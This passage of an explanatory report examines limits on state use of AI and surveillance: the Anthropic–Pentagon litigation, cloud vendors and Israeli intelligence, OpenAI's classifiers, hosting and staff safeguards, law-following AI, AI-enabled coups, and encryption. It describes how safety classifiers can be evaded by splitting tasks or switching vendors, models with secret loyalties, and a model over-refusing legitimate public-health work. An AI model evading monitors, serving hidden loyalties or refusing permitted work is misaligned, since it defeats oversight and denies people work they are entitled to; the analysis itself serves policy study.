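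Katsas gave these words their ordinary meanings, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither requires a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what the company does, not why. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

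The two courts also focused on different stages of a model's development and use. Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the Pentagon already had, while Katsas looked at how the company makes its models. He stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the department would need new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

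Both descriptions can be accurate. The bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms that no technical controls enforced, but a company that trains models also influences what its next one will refuse to do. The majority's argument would apply to any AI developer, as government lawyers conceded in California when they accepted that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Anthropic differed from other developers in refusing the Pentagon's terms.

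The rulings conflict more directly on free speech. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for advocating AI regulation. Lin found that the restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and that the department first raised a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. She also relied on a filing in which the government described a secretly altered model as a danger whatever the contract allowed, so in her view accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company.

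Lin had other evidence that the stated fear was not genuine. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it, according to news reports. Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which attacked the company's ideology, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the formal exclusion under FASCSA.

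The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department had needed to move quickly. It held that any mistake over notice was harmless, because Anthropic had received the supporting documents on 19 March and Hegseth had considered and rejected its objections by 3 June. Lin saw no urgency, since the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new version. She reasoned that an earlier hearing would have let Anthropic correct the mistaken belief that it could switch Claude off.

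Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe different threats.

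Henderson also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. As she described the majority's logic, a contractor poses a supply-chain risk if it is "willing and able" to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. A vendor may therefore be excluded because it can enforce its usage policy, although the policy would be weak if it could not.

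On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Even if Anthropic wins completely, the Pentagon will not have to accept the company's usage policy, because Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose another vendor.

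### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

A breach can come to light even when the vendor has not seen it, as Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language site *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. By July the unit reportedly held about 11,500 terabytes of data there, or roughly 200 million hours of audio. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

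Three months earlier, Microsoft had announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August report it commissioned a second review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Microsoft had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry, while continuing other work such as cybersecurity.

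The reviewers did not open the unit's files, because Microsoft promises its customers not to look at their content. They worked from the company's accounts, emails and internal documents. Smith thanked the *Guardian* and said that its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain. The promise that protects ordinary customers can also prevent a provider from finding out that a state has breached its terms.

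Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft ran the service on its own machines, so it could turn the service off. But it did not act until seven weeks after the first article. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings within days of publication and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If that is right, the unit kept its surveillance archive and suffered only the inconvenience of moving it.

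### Project Nimbus

A government can also negotiate a contract that prevents a vendor from withdrawing its services. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on leaked finance ministry documents, reported that the contract bars both companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel's use of the services breaks their policies. A company that did so would reportedly face financial penalties and legal action. Israeli officials had foreseen that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might press the companies to withdraw.

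The reported Nimbus terms go further than the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause. A company that accepts the Pentagon's clause gives up its own restrictions but can still decline to renew the contract. Under the Nimbus terms, a company that did what Microsoft did in September 2025 would be in breach.

The documents also reportedly describe a way round foreign secrecy orders. If a foreign court ordered one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and not tell Israel, the company would pay the Israeli government a sum based on the foreign country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (code 1) or 3,900 shekels for Italy (code 39).

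Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations. Google has also said that Nimbus customers must follow its terms of service, which is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on enforcing them. The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot check which account is right.

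## Safeguards built into AI models and their hosting

A vendor that cannot see how a government uses its model can do little to enforce contractual limits on that use. It can build those limits into the model or the service that runs it, so that a forbidden request fails even if nobody at the company knows about it. Developers can train the model to refuse some requests, screen its inputs and outputs with separate programs, host it on servers they can access, and have their own staff work alongside users.

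OpenAI says it does all of this under the agreement it reached with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day the government turned against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the next day, lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The company called its red lines "more enforceable" than Anthropic's and said other AI companies had relied mainly on usage policies.

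### Trained refusals

A language model first learns to predict text, and picks up both useful and harmful knowledge in the process. Developers then train it further on sample requests, rewarding it for helping with acceptable ones and declining the others. This training changes the model's weights, the same numbers that let it translate or write code, so an administrator has no separate refusal rule to switch off.

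The model receives only the text of the request, any attached documents, and standing instructions from whoever runs the service. It can decline to write something, but it usually cannot verify the user's stated purpose. Some users find ways to get a model to comply when it should refuse. Models also refuse legitimate work, as Claude did with some requests from the US public health agency.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported on a Pentagon contract document that sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The evidence is mixed. The Freedom of Information Act request for the documents asked only for final contracts, and none of those released was marked as a draft. Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates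 that OpenAI accepted that version of the contract. A government lawyer confirmed that the contract document was the signed agreement, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

A model with a low refusal rate could still refuse the few uses that cross a red line. But developers would have to train it to distinguish them from ordinary military work, which can look similar in a prompt.

### Classifiers

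Classifiers are small models that monitor a larger one and can block it from performing specific actions, as Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains. They can screen the user's prompt and the model's output. Because they are separate programs, a company can update them without retraining the main model. OpenAI said running and updating its own classifiers would help it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

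Classifiers analyse text, which rarely reveals the legal basis for a task. Suppose an analyst asks a model to match 5,000 phone numbers with location records and summarise where each owner went last week. The owners could be members of a foreign militia or people who attended a protest in Ohio. Whether the task is lawful depends on who they are, how the agency got the records and what authority it has, and the analyst does not have to mention any of this. An analyst could also split the work into steps that look routine, such as cleaning a table and sorting it by time.

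When breaches are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Military staff might send a million prompts a month, of which 100 belong to a forbidden surveillance project. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 10,089 prompts, of which only 90 are real breaches. At five minutes each, checking them would take 841 hours, or a month's work for about five people with security clearances. If the classifier blocked prompts instead of flagging them, it would stop 9,999 legitimate requests a month.

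Large projects should be easier to catch if the classifier's misses are independent of each other, because each prompt gives it another chance. Even with only a 10 per cent chance of catching each forbidden prompt, its chance of missing all the prompts in a 100-prompt project would be 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. But if the classifier misses the first prompt because the text does not reveal its purpose, it will probably miss the other 99 for the same reason.

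### Cloud-only hosting

Cloud-only deployment runs a model only on central servers, while edge deployment puts it on a device in the field, such as a laptop, vehicle or drone. Cloud-only hosting limits use by letting the company put its filters between the user and the model, though the hosting itself does not inspect anything. It also limits use in weapons, because a weapon that depends on a distant server needs a working connection.

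OpenAI argued that its agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would require edge deployment, which the agreement doesn't allow. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who consulted a national security law expert, replies that a model in the cloud can steer a weapon remotely, just as human pilots steer drones. The objection is correct, but hosting still matters because an enemy can jam the connection, and a weapon meant to keep fighting without one needs a model on board.

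A model can also help to kill people without steering a weapon, since it can choose targets from a list of coordinates as easily on a server as on a drone. In March the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran for tasks including "target identification", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

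Surveillance analysis is even better suited to the cloud, because the records are already in data centres and an analyst studying last month's phone locations can wait a few seconds for an answer. Cloud-only hosting therefore restricts autonomous weapons far more than surveillance. Limiting surveillance depends on the other safeguards.

### Company staff in the loop

OpenAI promised that engineers with security clearances would help the government use its models, with safety researchers also "in the loop". Unlike a classifier, these engineers can ask what a project is for and notice when a tool built for one purpose is being used for another. AI can also take over work from people who could have stopped a bad order by refusing to carry it out, and the engineers make up for a small part of that loss because they can refuse too.

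The independence of OpenAI's engineers is less certain. Contract papers obtained by The Intercept show that they can work with combatant commands and in theatres of war. Their task is to help government staff install and use the system, which is different from policing it. They work for a company that wants to keep its customer, the government controls their clearances, and secrecy rules limit whom they can tell about what they see. The expert consulted for the guest post was very sceptical that OpenAI staff would have a meaningful role in sensitive operations.

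The same amendment, dated 27 February, has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of its text. The section might give the staff real inspection powers. None of the released papers on Google's and xAI's equivalent agreements has such a section.

### When the customer holds the weights

These safeguards weaken at different rates if a government obtains the weights and runs the model on its own closed network.

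| Safeguard | Who can change it while the company hosts the model | What is left once the customer holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The company, by retraining | Refusals remain until the customer retrains the model |
| Classifiers | The company, and the customer if the contract lets it demand changes | Only the classifiers that the customer keeps running |
| Cloud-only hosting | The company and its cloud provider | Nothing, because the customer can copy the model to any suitable machine |
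| Company staff | The company assigns them and the government clears them | Only the staff whom the customer still admits |

Refusals trained into a model last longer than other safeguards because they are part of the weights, but further training can weaken them. A contract could forbid the customer from retraining the model, but if the model runs on a closed network, the company might never learn of a breach.

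OpenAI's classified deployment falls between these cases. The company says it runs the safety stack, its name for the filters and other safeguards around the model. But the government decides who may connect to a classified network, so OpenAI can update its filters there only as long as officials allow it.

### The claim to be "more enforceable"

The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than the company's red lines. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the kind of term Anthropic refused. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the directive.

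OpenAI says that later changes to surveillance and weapons rules would not loosen the contract, because it refers to those rules as they exist today. The guest post responds that the clause on lawful purposes carries no date, unlike the reference to the directive, and that the expert it cites also doubted OpenAI's reading. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, saw nothing in the published terms to stop the department from changing its policies, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*.

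The first version of the surveillance clause banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Jain pointed out that an agency that used AI to analyse enough purchased data could in effect be conducting mass surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI published additional language that bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. The new language appears to close the gap Jain described, and it forbids something the government interprets the law as allowing.

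The words "deliberate" and "intentionally" in the new language leave another gap, because an agency could argue that any monitoring of Americans is incidental when a model analyses communications collected abroad. Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, had objected to the original terms because Executive Order 12333 lets agencies collect such communications and keep Americans' messages that they pick up along the way.

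OpenAI's comparison with Anthropic is fair in one respect. In the deterrence model above, OpenAI's filters could raise C, the cost of getting round a technical limit, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do. OpenAI's staff could raise p, the chance of punishment. How much the filters and staff raise these values depends on terms the public has not seen. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) complained that Americans would have to take OpenAI's and Hegseth's word for it.

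It is unclear whether OpenAI may block a use that is lawful but crosses a red line. The guest post concludes that the red lines can hold only if OpenAI has this power, and the company does claim "full discretion" over its safety stack. But that would give OpenAI much the same veto that the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic. If OpenAI may block only unlawful uses, its filters enforce the law as the government interprets it, and an official can contest a refusal by citing a legal opinion from the government's own lawyers. The Pentagon may also have accepted OpenAI's discretion while expecting the company never to use it.

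OpenAI said in February that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Doing so became riskier in September, when the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion, relying partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into its model. OpenAI's safeguards could be used against it in a similar dispute.

### The agreement since March

OpenAI (2026) wrote to Amnesty International on 12 May that it "will incorporate technical guardrails designed to refuse, limit, or redirect" requests for prohibited uses. More than ten weeks after the agreement, the company was still describing these guardrails in the future tense. It also wrote that if it found a breach it would "work with the Department to remediate", which is milder than termination. The letter and the contract papers do not show whether the guardrails have ever blocked a military request.

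OpenAI also said in March that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this would take "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The company had earlier said that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs covert intelligence. But Nolan pointed out that this exclusion would not automatically stop the military from analysing purchased data under Title 10, which generally governs the armed forces and covers some of the Defense Intelligence Agency's work. Excluding the agencies themselves, rather than a legal category of work, should be a stricter limit, if the final contract does so.

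The boundary between military and intelligence work is still hard to draw. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* found that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch, when it published the March language. Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, once led Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. A contract with Cyber Command does not breach a promise about the NSA, but outsiders would struggle to tell whose work a model was doing.

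In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, which is different from using them to spy. The same month, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* announced an initiative to give democratic oversight bodies training and tools to check how governments use AI for national security. If such bodies gained access to the classified records, they could see far more than a vendor's classifiers detect.

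Use of OpenAI's products has also grown outside the classified network. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which serves three million military and civilian staff. The Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work on 31 August after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

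Competition may matter more than any of these changes. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, but Google accepted looser ones in April. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information. The contract reportedly describes the system as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had tried for two months to prevent the deal, called it "shameful", according to Fortune (2026).

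On 1 May the Pentagon announced deals to bring systems from Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others onto its classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). With several suppliers, an official can try another model if OpenAI's filter blocks a request. Getting round the safeguards is then only as hard as getting round those of the least protected model that is good enough for the job.

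### Models that refuse unlawful orders

Some researchers want every capable model to refuse illegal orders, so that protection does not depend on one company's deal. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when breaking it would serve the person giving the orders. The paper focuses on agents that can carry out tasks on a computer as competently as a human expert, and that could commit acts that would be crimes if a person did them.

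The argument draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. An employee who commits fraud on a manager's orders is still responsible for it, and agents have always been assumed to have their own duty to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which restates the proposal, explains that this assumption helps stop the person in charge from profiting by passing harm on to others. That protection is lost when the agent is a machine that obeys every order.

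The case for ensuring that AI agents obey the law is strongest when governments use them. A company that uses an AI agent to commit fraud still has to fear the police, but an official acting on a superior's orders may not. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) therefore argues that before giving agents government power, it is essential to verify that they will obey the law even when told not to.

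*AI-enabled coups*, written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers the extreme case. It argues that leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials could use AI to seize power, even in established democracies. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and civil servants, some of whom might refuse to help. The paper warns that an AI workforce could instead be loyal to a single leader, that a model could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that a few people could gain exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

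Training models to follow the law addresses the danger of a loyal workforce most directly. It helps less against secret loyalties, because a model that secretly served one person might still behave lawfully in every test. Exclusive access needs a different remedy, such as letting several institutions use and inspect the strongest models, so that no leader has abilities that courts, legislators and rivals lack.

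Developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI said in its letter to Amnesty that its Model Spec was meant to prevent assistance with critical harms, including mass domestic surveillance and persecution. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and asks it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with these public standards. But a company may train a special version for a government, and the public standard may not apply to it. OpenAI's letter presented the Model Spec as part of its commercial standards.

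### Whether a model can judge legality

The main objection is that a model cannot reliably tell what is legal. It often lacks the facts, for the same reasons a classifier does. Even with all the facts, it may face a question on which judges disagree, as they did about whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, which are hard to apply to a machine.

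Another difficulty is deciding whose interpretation of the law the model should follow. In 2001, executive branch lawyers secretly approved warrantless surveillance. A model trained to defer to official legal opinions would have followed theirs. A model that relied on its own reading of the law might have refused, but then the private company that trained it would have overruled the government's lawyers, which the Pentagon says it will not accept.

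One reply is that the law already requires imperfect people to make such judgements. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, though few are lawyers. A model could likewise refuse only in clear cases, such as an order to defy a court ruling or fire on a peaceful crowd. This would not settle the disputed questions in surveillance law, but it would cover most of the orders needed to carry out a coup.

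The model does not need to be certain either. Let P be the probability that an order is unlawful, H the harm of obeying an unlawful order and R the harm of refusing a lawful one. Refusing does less harm on average when P × H is greater than (1 − P) × R, which is the same as

P > R ÷ (R + H).

If obeying an unlawful order would do nine times as much harm as refusing a lawful one, the model should refuse when the probability that the order is unlawful exceeds 10 per cent. That ratio might apply to an order to compile files on everyone who attended a protest. For an order to translate an intercepted message during an attack, wrongly refusing might do nine times as much harm as wrongly obeying, and the model should then refuse only above 90 per cent. Somebody still has to decide how bad each error is, and a legislature has a better claim to do so than an AI company.

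A model can also require evidence of legal approval instead of refusing outright. For example, it could require a judge's digital signature before searching Americans' messages, as in the search program described earlier. The judge would decide whether the search was legal, and the model would only check that the signature was valid. This works where the law already requires someone else's approval, but not where it leaves the decision to the official making the request.

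Even with perfect legal judgement, a model that only follows the law would permit harmful uses that are legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI systems do so at superhuman speed or scale. For example, an official might harmlessly read purchased data on one person, but cause harm by using AI to do the same for millions. A law-following model would help with that unless a legislature had forbidden it, much like a vendor that had agreed to "all lawful uses". Anthropic's constitution tries to avoid this by asking the model to consider whether a use of power is legitimate as well as legal, which gives the model more room to prevent abuse and the company more influence over the state.

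Law-following AI is still at an early stage. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) calls it only a "plausibly desirable" form of AI. It also depends on who holds the weights, because a government that can retrain a model can train it to obey the government instead of the law. A court or legislature relying on a law-following model would need proof that the government was running the approved version, which sealed computing is partly meant to provide.

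## End-to-end encryption and warrants that cannot be carried out

With end-to-end encryption, only the people communicating hold the keys, so the company running the service cannot give a government readable copies of their messages, even under a valid warrant. This makes encryption a firmer limit than a model's training or filters, which a company can change. American officials call it "warrant-proof" encryption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025). It also limits what an agency's AI models can read. They could summarise a million readable messages at low cost, but they cannot summarise messages that the agency cannot decrypt.

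### How two phones agree on a key

When two people send each other a secret key, someone may intercept it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to agree on a key even if an eavesdropper sees every message they exchange.

1. Alice secretly chooses 5. She works out 2⁵ = 32, divides by 29 and sends Bob the remainder, 3.
2. Bob secretly chooses 12. He works out 2¹² = 4,096, divides by 29 and sends Alice the remainder, 7.
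3. Alice raises Bob's 7 to the power of 5, which gives 16,807. The remainder after dividing by 29 is 16.
4. Bob raises Alice's 3 to the power of 12, which gives 531,441. The remainder is also 16.

Both now have the number 16, which neither of them sent. The method works because (2¹²)⁵ and (2⁵)¹² both equal 2⁶⁰, and taking remainders along the way does not change the final remainder.

An eavesdropper has seen 29, 2, 3 and 7. To find the key, she has to work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 29. If she tried the powers in order, she would succeed on her fifth guess. Real systems of this kind use prime numbers more than 600 digits long, and no published method lets an ordinary computer find the secret power in a useful time. Most messaging apps apply the same idea to points on a curve, which gives similar protection with shorter numbers. The phones then use the shared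 number to make a key for an ordinary cipher.

Alice cannot tell from the arithmetic who sent her the 7. The provider passes these numbers between phones, so a dishonest provider could substitute its own numbers, agree on one key with Alice and another with Bob, and read everything they send each other. Apps let users check for this by comparing a code derived from both people's public keys, but users have to make the effort to do so.

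### Changing keys

If two phones used one key for years, anyone who stole it could read every message they had exchanged. The messaging app Signal therefore changes keys constantly, and WhatsApp uses the same protocol. After each message, the phone puts the current key through a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, keeps the result as the next key and deletes the old one. Police who copy the keys today cannot use them to unlock messages they recorded from the network last week.

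The phones also repeat the Diffie-Hellman exchange as the conversation goes back and forth. In the example, Alice might replace her 5 with a new secret number, 9. Since 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 19, she sends Bob 19. She combines her 9 with Bob's earlier 7, Bob combines his 12 with her 19, and both get 20. A thief who had copied Alice's 5 and the old key, 16, would still need the 9 or the 12. With numbers of realistic size, he could not work out either one, so he could not read later messages unless he still had access to one of the phones.

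These changes protect messages on their way between phones, but not messages left on the screen of an unlocked phone or copies uploaded to a backup.

### What a provider can still hand over

In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded records on two phone numbers from Open Whisper Systems, which then ran Signal. Only one had an account. The company handed over the time it was created and the date it last connected to the service. The company had no contact lists, group names or message records to give.

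Other services keep more data, even if they cannot read messages. An internal FBI guide from January 2021, which the transparency group Property of the People obtained, listed what investigators could expect to get from each app.

| App | Message content | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | None | When the user registered and last connected |
| WhatsApp | None from WhatsApp, but an iPhone user's iCloud backup might contain copies | The user's contacts, and the sender and recipient of each new message, sent to investigators every 15 minutes |
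| iMessage | Messages in an iCloud backup, with the keys to read them | Up to 25 days of records of numbers looked up before messaging |

End-to-end encryption hides what people wrote but not the metadata, because the network still has to deliver each message. Metadata also suits automated analysis, because a program can map a protest group from its members' contacts without reading their messages.

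Investigators can sometimes get the content itself from backups. Under Apple's standard settings, the company holds the keys to a customer's iCloud backup, so it can unlock the backup for police with a warrant. Since 2022 Apple has also offered an optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, that keeps the keys on the customer's devices. CyberInsider says the feature covers data including device backups, photos, notes and stored messages. Either person's backup may contain a whole conversation, so both people need to protect theirs.

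Encryption also cannot protect people from those they write to. In March 2025, senior US officials planning air strikes on Yemen accidentally added a journalist to their Signal group, and the app worked as designed and delivered the plans to him.

### How much the police are losing

Law enforcement officials say encryption is making them "go dark", meaning they can get a warrant but not the evidence. The best regular data are the US courts' annual counts of wiretaps. The figures below combine state and federal cases. The 2015 encryption figures come from The Washington Times (2016), and the rest come from U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2024* and *Wiretap Report 2025*.

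| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Encryption not broken | Not broken, as a share of all wiretaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) used the 2015 figures to argue that officials were exaggerating the problem encryption posed. That was a fair reading, since investigators had been unable to decrypt 11 of more than 4,000 wiretaps, but it no longer holds. WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for all its users in April 2016, too late to affect the 2015 count.

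The true share of 2025 wiretaps that met encryption may be higher than 28 per cent. Prosecutors had sent no report on 329 of that year's wiretaps, and if the encryption figures come only from prosecutors' reports, the share among the remaining 1,406 is 35 per cent. Investigators may also not seek a wiretap for an app they know they cannot read, and the figures leave out those cases. However, a wiretap that meets encryption may still pick up ordinary phone calls, so unreadable messages do not necessarily mean that the investigation failed. Arrests from wiretaps rose 3 per cent in 2025 although the number of wiretaps fell 24 per cent.

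Blaming encryption for that fall would be a mistake, because the Drug Enforcement Administration alone reported 741 fewer wiretaps in 2025, after clearing a backlog the year before, while the national total fell by only 562. Prosecutors also report inconsistently. According to the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, warned in a 2021 study that each county prosecutor might interpret the reporting form differently. The counts exclude surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

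The FBI's own figures for locked phones were much less reliable. In January 2018, FBI director Christopher Wray said that the bureau had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the previous fiscal year despite having legal authority, according to ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones*. Officials repeated the figure for about seven months. WLRN's *FBI Over-Counted Encrypted Phones Connected To Crimes* (2018) reported that the FBI admitted in May that the figure was wrong, because programming errors had led it to count the same phones more than once across three databases. The Washington Post put the real number at between 1,000 and 2,000.

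The FBI did not supply a corrected figure. Techdirt's *DOJ, FBI Issuing Corrections To Statements, Testimony Containing Bogus Uncracked Device Numbers* (2018) reported that officials had replaced the number in published speeches with asterisks and a note that the correct one would be "substantially lower". The EFF pointed out that Wray had made the count central to the case for giving police special access to encrypted devices. Even so, investigators suffer a real loss if they cannot open a thousand phones that they may lawfully search.

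### Hacking instead of decrypting

Investigators can often avoid the encryption by breaking into the device. Upturn, a non-profit research group, found in 2020 that at least 2,000 American law enforcement agencies had bought tools that extract data from phones, and that police used them in cases as minor as shoplifting. The tools exploit flaws in a phone's software, so they may stop working when the manufacturer issues an update.

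European police have hacked whole networks. In 2020 French investigators put malicious software on phones sold by EncroChat, an encrypted service popular with organised criminals, and read messages before the phones encrypted them. By June 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests from the operation. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone company, Anom, in an operation that led to more than 800 arrests in 2021.

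Police also have far more data from other sources than they had before smartphones, including phone locations, purchased records and licence plate scans. These often help identify a suspect, but they can't replace a message in which two people plan a murder.

In the deterrence model above, encryption raises the cost of a search but does not prevent it, because agencies can hack phones. An agency might pay hundreds of thousands of dollars to open one suspect's phone but could not afford to do so for everyone in a city, so encryption restores some of the protection that cheap surveillance removed. The protection weakens when one hack lets police search many phones, as with EncroChat, which had tens of thousands of users. Hacking also gives the state a reason to keep software flaws secret, which leaves everyone else's phones exposed to the same attack.

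### Apple and the FBI

The best-known American dispute began after a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had a warrant for an iPhone that one of them had used for work but did not know its passcode. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other rulings.

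The judge ordered Apple to write a version of its software that would accept passcode guesses from a computer, but not to break any encryption. This version would also remove the defences that could erase the phone's data after ten wrong passcodes and that made users wait longer after repeated errors. Each guess would still take the phone about 80 milliseconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 13 minutes, and trying all the six-digit codes would take 22 hours. A random six-character code of lower-case letters and digits could take more than five years, so the owner's choice of passcode can matter more than the strength of the cipher.

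The government argued that it wanted help with a single phone belonging to a dead terrorist. Apple replied that a court should not force a company to write software that weakens its own product, and that police would soon demand the same software for other phones. The Manhattan district attorney said at the time that his office alone had 175 iPhones it could not open, which supports both Apple's prediction and the government's claim that the problem went beyond one case.

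No appeals court settled the question. A federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar demand in a drug case, and in March the Justice Department withdrew from the California case because an outside company had found a way into the phone. Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price of getting in at $900,000. AP's *FBI Overstated Encryption Problem With Cell Phones* reports that the Justice Department's inspector general found the FBI could have tried harder to open the phone before going to court. One outside vendor had almost finished a method when the bureau applied for the order.

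### The British notices to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to build or keep the ability to give the state access, so that warrants can be carried out. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and officials still need a separate warrant to obtain anyone's data.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the UK government had used this power to demand access to anything that any Apple customer in the world stored on iCloud, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Apple could not comply for customers who had turned on Advanced Data Protection, because it did not have their keys. Later that month it stopped offering the feature to new users in the UK and told existing users there that they would have to turn it off. Apple could then read British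 customers' backups again, and so could hand them over under a warrant. iMessage and FaceTime remained end-to-end encrypted.

The government made Apple stop offering the encryption, which was much easier than breaking it because Apple has staff, shops and revenue in Britain. Signal, which earns little there, has threatened to leave the country rather than weaken its encryption. A technical limit is therefore vulnerable to a legal order if it depends on one large company's willingness to offer it, even when the encryption itself is sound.

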